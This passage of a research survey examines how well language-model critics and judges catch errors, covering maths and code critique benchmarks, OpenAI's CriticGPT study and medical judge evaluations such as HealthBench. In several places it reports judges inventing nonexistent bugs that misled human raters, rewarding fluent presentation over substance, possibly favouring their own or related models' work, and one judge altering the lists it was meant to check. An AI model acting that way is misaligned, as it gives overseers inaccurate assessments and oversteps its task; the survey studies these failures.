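Many real critics instead flag too few answers. Vicuna-13b flagged 22% of the Tsinghua answers with one prompt and under 5% with another. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, accepting wrong answers accounted for 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors. A benchmark needs a metric that penalises both flagging too many answers and flagging too few.

### Labels without specialists

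The Google labels come entirely from answer keys and automatic tests. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 re-mark the answers, and people settled any disagreement between GPT-4 and the key.

Their examples show why the second check was worth doing. One model answered "C) 120" to a question about two machines making yo-yos, where option C was 36 minutes. The letter matched the key, but the number was wrong. A program that was supposed to pick out words with a prime number of letters checked only for 2, 3, 5 and 7. It passed every test but would miss an 11-letter word. The automatic marking also rejected a correct answer, "Polk County", because the key was "polk". The reviewers also found date questions with no correct option.

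People intervened only when GPT-4 and the key disagreed, so a mistake the two shared would go uncorrected, and GPT-4 would get credit as a critic for repeating it. This gives GPT-4 some advantage, though probably not enough to explain its 22-point lead over the next general-purpose model with the same kind of prompt.

Specialists can find far more errors in harder material. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists reviewed 56 problems from a benchmark called CritPt and found faults in 21. They repaired 19, dropped two and worked out their own solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on the original 70 problems and 88% on the corrected 54. The faults may not account for the whole increase, because the two sets differ. Still, anyone using the original key would have badly underestimated the model, and a critic tested against such a key would lose marks for correct judgments.

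Both CriticBench benchmarks also use only tasks with answers that someone can write down in advance or test for. They can't show whether a critic would notice that a correct two-sentence reply about whey leaves out something a parent needs to know. A dietitian would have to decide whether that omission counts as an error.

### What newer models achieve

All the scores above for the two CriticBenches come from models that developers have long since replaced. *RealCritic* lists the Google data as unreleased, which makes it hard to test newer models on it. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) used the Tsinghua set to test small models trained as critics. The best evidence on stronger models comes from two newer tests of mathematical reasoning, which require a critic to locate the error.

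In *ProcessBench* (2024), the critic names the first wrong step in a solution or says that there isn't one. Its score is an F1 that balances accuracy on wrong and right solutions, so a critic that flags every solution scores zero. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found the error in 58.0% of the wrong GSM8K solutions and accepted 95.3% of the right ones, for a score of 72.1. On harder olympiad problems, it found only 35.3% of the errors. A critic can also rightly reject a solution but blame the wrong step, as *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes. ProcessBench counts this as a failure, but neither CriticBench would detect it.

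Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Hard2Verify*. They had people with mathematical training, most of them at an advanced graduate level, mark every step of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. The solutions contain 1,860 steps, and marking them took over 500 hours. A step counts as wrong if it is false, poorly justified or built on an earlier mistake.

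GPT-5 scored a balanced F1 of 85.8 on individual steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1, Claude Sonnet 4 60.4 and GPT-4.1 24.7. The weak critics accepted almost every step. GPT-4.1's two summary scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. The small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9, so size matters less than it did in 2023. Naming the first wrong step was harder than marking each step, and GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the harder task.

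*Hard2Verify* also helps to separate the two explanations for weak self-critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so at least part of the problem is that Gemini's mistakes are hard to see, rather than that Gemini has a blind spot for its own work.

Critics had not clearly improved on this test by August 2026. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 85.3 for GPT-5.4 with the original prompt, about the same as GPT-5. With the paper's own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Gemini's score is 14 points lower than version 2.5's, and the new prompt is a more likely cause than a decline in the model. The prompt told critics to report only defects they could describe specifically, which may have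 led them to leave out errors they had detected. When Opus flagged a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Luo and colleagues scored only the verdict because earlier research had found that correct conclusions usually come with correct reasoning. But an individual critique can reach the correct verdict through seriously flawed reasoning.

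*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit, so the human annotator preferred B. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 identified the missing name and the excess length, but o3-mini preferred B because it had the heading "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji, and never checked the length. Either CriticBench would give full marks to a verdict reached in that way.

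The paper measured how many of the annotators' reasons appeared among each model's top five. In this example, o3 matched three of four and o3-mini matched none. Over the whole test, the two models chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's share of matched reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the annotators' reasons. Their other reasons weren't necessarily wrong, since a valid point that the annotator hadn't listed didn't count as a match.

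A critique can reach the right verdict while endorsing the error. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two critiques that correctly preferred the same answer. One identified a unit conversion mistake in the rejected answer. The other called the rejected answer's conclusion of "about 5 minutes" factually correct and based its preference largely on presentation.

It is uncertain how often this happens. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers and checked whether judges that chose the better answer also gave a reason that supported the choice. On a set of hard items, the share of correct choices with a supporting reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were so small that the interval for Gemini runs from 11% to 78%. A language model checked the reasons, although it agreed with a human annotator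 on 92% of a sample.

One remedy is to give credit only when the critic identifies the actual fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does this for answers that cite an outdated document. The judge has to name the document and select "replaced" from a short list of reasons, so a vague complaint about content counts as a miss. This works when the fault is known in advance and fits a category. When critiques are open-ended, someone has to assess the text of the critique, as *CriticEval* (2024) does.

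A critique's text can be useful even when the location of the error is already known. Wang and colleagues at Amazon had a model retry 877 maths solutions that their critics had flagged. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also given the explanation and a severity rating for each fault.

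## Scoring the text of a critique

*RealCritic* reports how often a critique reaches the right verdict with a poor analysis. Graduate students in science and engineering read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B had written of maths solutions from the Tsinghua CriticBench. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 123 critiques, 100 of which had the right verdict. The analysis was poor in 32 of those 100, because the critic either rejected a wrong solution without finding the actual error or accepted a correct solution while calling one of its steps faulty.

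The same check doesn't work for critiques with the wrong verdict. The students marked those as poor only if the analysis contradicted the verdict, so a critique that praised every step of a wrong solution and then passed it counted as high quality.

Researchers have scored a critique's text by comparing it with a reference critique, checking each claim in it, or testing whether it leads to a better answer.

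### Comparing a critique with a reference

*CriticEval* covers four tasks. In feedback, the critic assesses one answer; in comparison, it assesses two and picks the better; in correction, it rewrites an answer; and in meta-feedback, it scores another model's critique. The tasks draw on nine scenarios: translation, summaries, question answering, general chat, harmful requests, maths solved in words, maths solved by writing a program, and code with and without the results of running it. Each scenario has about 100 inputs, with answers of low, medium and high quality.

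GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, with access to the answer key for maths and code, and human annotators revised them. GPT-4 then scores each new critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference, which counts as an 8. The team checked these scores against human ones using rank correlation.

| Task of the critic | GPT-4 with references | GPT-4 without references | People |
|---|---|---|---|
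| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correction | 0.82 | not reported | 0.87 |
| Comparison | 0.70 | not reported | 0.77 |

The reference helps only graders that can use it. GPT-3.5's correlation on feedback barely rose, from 0.16 without references to 0.17 with them.

The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. Across all the models that *CriticEval* tested as graders, most of them weak, the correlation on feedback was 0.23 for maths and code but only 0.03 for the other five scenarios. GPT-4 did far better overall, but a team shouldn't assume that the 0.66 carries over to critiques of dietary advice. Those critiques have more in common with question answering, where the average grader's correlation was 0.14, than with code.

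Critics gave slightly worse feedback on better answers. Their feedback scored an average of 5.14 on low-quality answers, 4.76 on medium-quality ones and 4.66 on high-quality ones. The critics' numerical scores don't show the same steady decline, but a plausible reason for the drop in feedback quality is that better answers had subtler errors. Annotators classified about 75% of the errors in low-quality answers as obvious, while in high-quality answers they classified 20% as obvious and 48% as subtle. If that pattern holds for newer models, critics will have more difficulty giving useful feedback as answers improve.

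Annotators also sorted the critiques' faults into 11 types. The most common faults in feedback were missing an error and failing to give a useful suggestion for fixing one. Others included treating correct content as wrong, making false statements and rambling. Critiques with omissions or inaccuracies generally received the lowest marks.

### When the grader also drafted the reference

GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques and helped people score the answers. It then earned the highest feedback score as a critic, 7.84, just below the 8 given to a reference critique. InternLM2-20B, an open model, scored 6.03, and GPT-3.5 scored 5.21.

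GPT-4 was probably the best critic anyway, but GPT-4's marks may exaggerate its lead. *CriticEval* also measures how closely critics' scores for answers match human scores, which requires no grading of text. InternLM2 is 59% of the way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-turbo on that measure, but only 31% of the way when GPT-4 marks the text of the critiques. Favouritism would produce this difference, but it could also arise because writing a good critique and choosing a good score are different skills.

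The check against human marks doesn't settle whether GPT-4 overrates its own work. For correction and comparison, people scored 450 outputs from five models, none of which was GPT-4. The feedback check did include GPT-4's critiques, but a correlation can miss inflated marks, especially if GPT-4's critiques are mostly the best in the set anyway.

Silva and colleagues' survey of model-graded judgements lists biases shared between models as an unsolved problem. It also describes a training method in which a model compared pairs of judgements. The model favoured the longer one, and the developers had to correct for this. *CriticEval* found no sign that GPT-4 favoured longer critiques when it had a concise reference to compare them with.

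A team that builds its own references can avoid most of this. Experts should write down what is wrong with an answer before they see a model's draft, because a fluent draft will influence what they notice. People should also score some critiques without knowing who wrote them, including some by the grader's own model. The team should compare the average marks for each critic as well as the correlation.

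### Checking a critique claim by claim

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures false statements and omissions separately, because a single mark doesn't show which of them lost a critique points. Its method, MetaCritique, splits a critique into single claims. Precision is the share of these claims that are true, and recall is the share of claims in a reference critique that the tested critique also makes. F1 combines the two, using the formula from the previous section.

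In an invented example, two critiques assess the long answer about the snack bar, which wrongly calls whey safe. The first identifies the whey error and points out that the child could react, but falsely claims that the answer doesn't warn about casein. The second makes three true but minor points and misses the whey error.

| Claim in the reference critique | Critique that finds the whey error | Critique with minor points only |
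|---|---|---|
| The answer wrongly calls whey safe | yes | no |
| The child could have a serious reaction | yes | no |
| The answer doesn't explain what to do if the child reacts | no | yes |
| It doesn't suggest asking an allergist | no | yes |
| It is longer than it needs to be | no | yes |
| Recall | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Precision | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The critique that would leave the child in danger scores much higher because every claim counts the same. An expert could fix this by weighting the reference claims, as in a rubric. If the first two claims each have a weight of 5 and the others each have a weight of 1, recall becomes 10/13 for the critique that finds the whey error and 3/13 for the other, and the F1 scores become 0.71 and 0.38.

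Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 for every step, from writing a reference answer and a reference critique to splitting the critiques into claims and judging each claim. They tested the method on 100 flawed answers to questions in reasoning, entailment (whether one statement follows from another), question answering and summarisation. Two postgraduates labelled the claims and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4 matched their labels on 85% to 89% of claims, about as often as another postgraduate who labelled a sample of 100. The best argument for the method is that judging whether a claim is true is much easier than marking a whole critique.

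The paper's main comparison is less convincing. On critiques written by models, MetaCritique's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human standard, compared with 0.38 for a score out of seven given directly by GPT-4. But the human standard is also an F1, calculated from the same GPT-4 references and list of claims, and people supplied only the yes-or-no labels. The test therefore compares MetaCritique's scores with the scores it would give if people corrected its labels. GPT-4's direct score might have correlated better with people's own opinions of the critiques. In the method's defence, annotators rated GPT-4's reference answers and critiques at about 6.5 out of 7.

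The reliance on GPT-4 also affects the ranking of critics.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| Auto-J, a small model trained on GPT-4's critiques | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |

The human critiques contained the fewest false claims but still scored below Auto-J's, because they were also scored on recall, meaning how much of GPT-4's reference critique they covered. The human critiques averaged 3.3 claims, compared with 7.0 in GPT-4's references and 8.1 in the model-written critiques collected for the study. A critique that points out only the one error that matters can therefore score lower than one that lists everything.

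Recall also gives no credit for a valid point that the reference lacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes recall unsuitable for creative tasks, where good suggestions vary widely. Good suggestions also vary in much professional advice, so precision is safer than recall when only one expert wrote the reference.

### Judging a critique by the corrected answer

Another approach scores a critique by the correction it produces instead of grading its text. In *RealCritic*, the critic is given a question and a stored solution, checks the solution step by step, names the first faulty step and writes a corrected solution. The score is the share of final answers that are right. The 2,093 items come from eight question sets, five in maths and three multiple-choice sets mainly in science. Half of the stored solutions are already right, so a critic that changes nothing scores about 50%. This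 design penalises invented flaws, because a critic that "corrects" a right answer usually loses the point.

One objection is that a strong model can repair an answer by solving the problem again, whatever its critique says. The paper's results show that this matters.

| Model | Answering from scratch | Critiquing and correcting a stored solution |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
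| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |

Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the stored solution and answering the question themselves. A high score on *RealCritic* may therefore come from a model's ability to solve the problem rather than from its critique.

The researchers wrote a prompt for another model to flag critics that solved the problem first, or that named an error and then avoided addressing it. When people reviewed 100 critiques by hand, 98 followed the required format, so the team left the check out of the final benchmark. But a critic can follow the format and still blame the wrong step, then recalculate everything after it without saying so and arrive at the right answer.

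A critic can also get full marks for approving a solution whose reasoning is flawed. The team deliberately took its correct solutions from weaker models, since these often reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In one such solution, a tiny model correctly states that 1/2¹⁰ has ten decimal places, but its argument about multiplying by the number of digits in the base makes no sense.

Some of the figures may reflect formatting more than critique. After reviewing its own answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on one set of multiple-choice questions, while o1-mini rose from 20.1% to 44.1% on college maths. These changes are suspiciously large. The critique prompt describes every question as a maths problem, and o1-mini's initial 20.1% was about half what weaker models scored.

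A cleaner test is to have the same model make the corrections, whichever model wrote the critique. *CriticEval* did this with InternLM2-20B, which corrected 7% of maths and code answers using critiques by Llama 2 70B, 10% using its own, and 51% using the human-revised references. The test also needs a control with no critique. On average across the models tested, 14.4% of corrections succeeded without any feedback, 13.0% with the model's own feedback and 43.7% with the references, so the models' own critiques gave no benefit on these tasks and may have done slight harm.

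The large gain from the reference critiques also calls for some caution, because GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted them. Almost any reviser can correct a response if the critique states the answer. To measure how well a critic explains errors, evaluators should remove the final answer from the critique before giving it to the reviser.

### Invented bugs in OpenAI's study

Outside maths and code, few answers have a key to check a correction against. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people rate the critiques instead, and planted errors to make the rating easier. Contractors OpenAI used for training ChatGPT inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly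 enforce this requirement.

Raters then saw four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, and how good it was overall. An overall score alone would hide the trade-off between a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim and one that makes two harmless quibbles.

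The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per item. OpenAI's specially trained critic, CriticGPT, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the human critics did, and raters preferred the model critiques more than 80% of the time. Raters preferred CriticGPT to the human critic in 63% of cases (95% interval roughly 58% to 67%) when the bugs were ones that ChatGPT had made naturally and a person had already caught. These natural bugs are a fairer test of everyday use than planted ones, though they exclude any that people had missed.

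The models also invented many more problems than people did. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT. People who edited CriticGPT's draft invented fewer than CriticGPT but more than people working alone, and their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's. McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as quite high.

Thoroughness and invention rise together, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. OpenAI could adjust the balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

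predicted human rating + *k* × number of passages criticised

where a larger *k* favours longer critiques. As with a critic that flags every answer, a high figure for bugs caught therefore proves little on its own.

Raters agreed with each other most on whether a critique had found the planted bug. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code, with no known bug to look for, they often disagreed about which was better. Experts who rate critiques of real answers may disagree in the same way. Planting errors makes the ratings more consistent, but planted errors differ from natural ones. CriticGPT learned to leave out some kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

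### Whether critiques improve people's verdicts

Invented flaws do the most harm when a reader believes them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the study for a general audience, reports that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about problems that didn't exist. It also says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but that figure is only how often another trainer preferred their critiques.

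The study tried to measure directly how critiques affect verdicts. Contractors saw two solutions to a contest problem, one right and one wrong, each with a critique by an early critic model. They had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for the problems, which were so hard that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution.

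Another experiment had more encouraging results. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, contractors read the critique and found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. When a second person rated flawless answers without a critique, they found a substantial fault in 6%. CriticGPT probably did find real errors. But the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and the contractors had just read an argument against each one, so the fourfold difference overstates how much the critiques improved their judgement. The other 76% of flagged answers, where contractors found no substantial fault, also took time to review.

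By late 2025 OpenAI had a successor reviewing real code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop reading a noisy reviewer. They express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

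Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment that is 60% likely to be correct saves an average of 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes. One that is 30% likely to be correct saves 9 − 5 − 7 = −3 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even point is 37.5%. It would be much lower for a comment about whey, where missing the error would do far more harm.

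Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Counting these changes avoids the main weakness of *RealCritic*, because the critic isn't grading its own repair, but it is still a rough measure. A programmer may make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a valid warning, and the figure doesn't include bugs the reviewer missed. To estimate how many bugs were missed, Trębacz and colleagues used issues that people had already confirmed, so they couldn't tell whether any new problems the reviewer reported were real.

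They also advise against using one critic for every purpose. A critic used in training can be oversensitive, because no person has to read its false alarms and it may have extra information about the task. A critic whose comments people read has to work out what the programmer intended, and each false alarm makes readers less likely to read the next comment.

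## Evidence from medicine, dietetics and mental health

Researchers can't run dietary advice, as they can code, to check whether it is safe. They therefore test judge models on health advice by comparing them with clinicians, who often disagree among themselves. A small 2024 study found that a judge model agreed with clinicians less often than the clinicians agreed with each other. Several newer studies help show whether that is still true.

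### Twenty-five questions in each field

Szymanski and colleagues wrote 25 questions about diet, on subjects such as managing a disease or avoiding an allergen, and 25 about mental health, including anxiety, autism and suicide. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its older GPT-3.5 each answered every question. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who averaged about 10 and 15 years in practice respectively, picked the better answer overall and on two narrower criteria per question, and explained every choice. GPT-4 did the same task twice, the second time with a prompt telling it to act as an expert in the field.

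| Agreement between GPT-4 and experts | Dietetics | Dietetics, expert prompt | Mental health | Mental health, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

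The experts agreed with each other on the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. (The paper's abstract compares these rates with only the judge's higher pair of figures, 68% and 64%.) The gap is wider after correcting for chance agreement. If both answers were chosen equally often, kappa in dietetics would be 0.28 for the judge with the ordinary prompt and 0.50 for the experts.

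The judge's overall figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if the experts' choices were pooled into a single verdict on each of 25 questions. If the team did pool them, the judge had an easier target than any individual expert did, and the real gap is wider than reported.

Each field had 25 questions, so the four-point gain from the expert prompt amounts to one question in each. The narrower criteria were tested on only about ten questions each, so most of the changes in those rows are also a single question. The one larger change is in clarity, where telling GPT-4 to act as a psychologist cut its agreement with psychologists from 70% to 40%. Szymanski's team suspects that the expert prompt made it favour technical answers. They also suggest that the judge did worse on accuracy in dietetics than in mental health because diet advice is full of fads and contradictions. That is plausible,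 but the gap is only two or three questions and could be due to chance.

### What the experts noticed

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Experts looked for advice that could hurt someone. One dietitian rejected an answer about the ketogenic diet for a person with diabetes because explaining the diet's dangers was far more important. A psychologist called another answer "Like harmful, bad" because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations didn't raise such problems. They mostly repeated details from the answers and credited them with following the instruction.

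GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. One psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a long list of symptoms could worry them needlessly. One dietitian liked an answer partly because it said "milk" rather than the less accurate "dairy".

Experts sometimes wanted more detail. A dietitian praised one answer for teaching the client why each food was a good choice, so telling a judge to prefer short answers wouldn't fix the problem. The judge and the experts both liked answers that referred people to a professional.

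One weakness of this part of the study is that GPT-4 wrote its two- or three-sentence explanation after choosing, so a harm it didn't mention may still have affected the choice. The experts' comments are good evidence of what experts care about, but weaker evidence of what the judge overlooked.

### Lay raters and the limits of the study

Ten lay people per field, recruited online, then picked the better answer to the same questions. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, and 76% with the expert prompt. The prompt moved the judge one question closer to the experts and one further from the public. Szymanski's team thinks the judge agrees with lay people because developers train models on lay people's preferences, which would also explain why both favor fuller answers, but the study can't test this.

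The paper reports a highly significant difference between lay raters and experts (*p* < 0.0001). That can't be right if each question counts as one observation, because the difference between 20 matches out of 25 and 16 out of 25 could easily be chance. The test may have counted each rater's vote separately, although ten votes on the same question aren't independent.

The same problem affects the main result. The 95% interval around the judge's 64% runs from about 45% to 83%, which includes the experts' own 75%. The judge is also several generations old, and it compared answers from two other models made by the same company, whose mistakes it may have shared. The study is useful for forming hypotheses about what judges miss, but its percentages are too imprecise to apply to any other judge.

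### Two reviews and many statistics

Two reviews from 2026 collect the later evidence. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* reports that agreement between LLM judges and people falls as tasks become less structured, from 0.82–0.93 for work such as documentation to 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning. The review's supplementary tables show that these ranges mix several different statistics, so they are not points on one scale.

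| Kind of task | Range given | Statistics behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, such as documentation | 0.82–0.93 | An intraclass correlation (0.82), two rates of raw agreement (82% and 92%) and a share of output rated "usable" (93%) |
| Semi-structured, such as summaries | 0.64–0.79 | Mainly rank correlations (0.64 to 0.79), plus a kappa of 0.74 |
| Complex reasoning, such as diagnosis | 0.47–0.71 | An intraclass correlation (0.47), macro-F1 scores (0.57 to 0.71) and raw agreement (64% to 68%) |

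An intraclass correlation measures how closely different raters' scores for the same item match, relative to how much the items vary. The 93% at the top of the range seems to describe the quality of generated documents, not agreement between a judge model and a person.

The 0.47 at the bottom comes from MedHELM, a broad test of medical models. A jury of three models agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, which was only 0.43. The 64% to 68% in the same row is a poorer result, even though the number is higher, because in Szymanski's study the judge fell short of the experts.

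Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, cover 134 studies published up to February 2026 and keep the statistics apart.

| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These medians are respectable, but each comes from a small part of the literature, and studies with a poor judge may be less likely to report the statistic. The claim that structured tasks are easier holds up when results are compared on the same statistic. Judges reached 89% raw agreement when they checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries against patient records, and 73% when they rated counselling. Mental health also produced some of the lowest and highest correlations, so no single figure can summarize how well judges do in that field. GPT-4o reached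 only 0.48 on the safety of counselling replies, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one dimension of a psychological safety rubric.

In one study in the review, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first measure is very easy to satisfy, because if two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any verdict will match one of them. In another study, raw agreement was 80% but kappa was 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others.

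Newer models still have this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 on altered concepts. Skewed labels may exaggerate the drop, but a judge tested only on ordinary cases may still miss errors.

### How judges fail in health care

Li and colleagues describe several kinds of failure in judge models. One of them, rewarding presentation over substance, is the closest to what Szymanski's experts noticed. Judges scored fluent writing as accurate, tidy writing as complete and confident writing as expert. In one study of clinical summaries, judges were poor at spotting invented facts. On some qualities, their scores also tracked expert opinion less closely than BERTScore, an older automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

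Judge models also write fluent medical language, but their clinical reasoning can be shallow. Judges that checked diagnostic codes confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled patients' past illnesses. These errors made the coding system look more accurate than it was.

Judges can also invent things. In a test on clinical trial design, a judge that was supposed to check how another model had matched two lists changed the lists instead. Small changes to a prompt made judges stricter or more lenient. One judge of medical students' consultations marked generously until researchers told it to be tougher. One judge did worse and cost more in Kinyarwanda than in English.

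The review also warns that a judge may overlook the errors of models from its own family, a problem this report discusses later. Because the review's examples come from separate studies, they don't show how common each failure is, or whether the strongest judges of late 2026 still fail in all these ways.

Most medical studies would have trouble detecting these failures. In the MedJUDGE review, 13 of the 49 studies used no human experts, and the rest used a median of three. Thirty-six did not test for bias. None examined whether the judge had the patient's history or took it into account. Taking ibuprofen may be reasonable advice for a sore knee but dangerous for a patient with a stomach ulcer, and a judge that sees only the advice can't tell whether the patient has one.

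### HealthBench and the physicians' rubrics

The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench define most of what counts as a good answer, which Szymanski's judge model had to work out itself. OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, on 34 of the criteria, such as whether an answer recommends hospital care in an emergency or asks for missing information.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes test data with 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, an answer and a criterion. For each case, two to five physicians, usually two, marked the criterion as met or not met. In total, 186 physicians took part.

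GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, while a grader that always returned "met" would score about 0.44. In a further breakdown, GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and the physicians' scores against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73.

HealthBench's grader agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other, unlike Szymanski's judge. Good criteria are a likely reason, but we can't attribute the whole difference to them, because HealthBench also used a newer model and a different kind of question, and the comparison doesn't include the same grader without the criteria. The result is also less impressive than "physician-level" sounds, since the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

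### Why the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of those splits and found that 81.8% of the variation in verdicts was specific to the case. The criterion explained 15.8%, and differences in how generous individual physicians were explained only 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement.

When a conversation lacked context or had an ambiguous question, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty, where the evidence itself is unclear, had no measurable effect. People writing test cases could therefore reduce disagreement by including the patient's age, medicines and history in the conversation. The gain would be modest, because missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

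The paper's data cannot establish its conclusion that the limit on agreement is largely structural. Each physician graded a case once and alone, so the data do not distinguish a considered difference of opinion from a misreading. In TASTE, discussion could resolve about a third of the disagreements. Physicians might resolve a similar share, and a judge that looks as good as one physician working alone could look worse against physicians who had discussed the case.

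### Equal agreement, different scores

Two graders can agree with physicians equally well and still give the same model very different marks. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way of building clinical language models, tested the open model Gemma-4-31B as a grader on OpenAI's 29,511 cases. Gemma's macro-F1 was 0.698, almost the same as GPT-4.1's and slightly higher than the physicians' 0.672. The physicians' score came from comparing each physician with the others who had marked the same case, which is a reasonably fair baseline.

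The team then used Gemma to grade answers from another model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher on the whole benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions, but 6.4 points lower on the part that uses only the 34 shared criteria. Some of the difference may come from gpt-oss-120b giving different answers in the two runs, but that doesn't easily explain why Gemma's scores were higher on the first two measures and lower on the third.

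A more likely reason is that the physicians' test covers only those 34 criteria, while the full benchmark has more than 48,000. A grader can pass the test and still be too generous on criteria that no second physician has marked. Other studies should follow *MeditronFO* in comparing models only when the same grader has marked them all, and in not comparing their results with published HealthBench scores.

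OpenAI has since released a successor that uses real conversations between clinicians and a model. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides about the benchmark, three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three rounds of review. This should produce sounder rubrics than one physician working alone, but the grader that applies them still needs to be tested.

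### When the rubric comes from another country

The most recent study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, November 2026), adapted part of HealthBench for Japan. GPT-5.5 translated 79 patient conversations and their rubrics, then searched Japanese sources and suggested changes. A specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted each item, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The final version has 1,022 criteria.

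Some of the changes are simple. One original rubric expected the answer to give an emergency number that doesn't work in Japan, where people ring 119. Other changes require medical knowledge. For a question about cough syrup, swapping in a Japanese brand name would have made the rubric penalise a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients.

The team graded the same answers under the translated and the localised rubrics. Verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria that had changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated the same grading. The ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A hospital could probably have used the translated rubric to choose between models, but if it had used the rubric to approve individual answers, it would have rejected some good Japanese advice for not following foreign rules.

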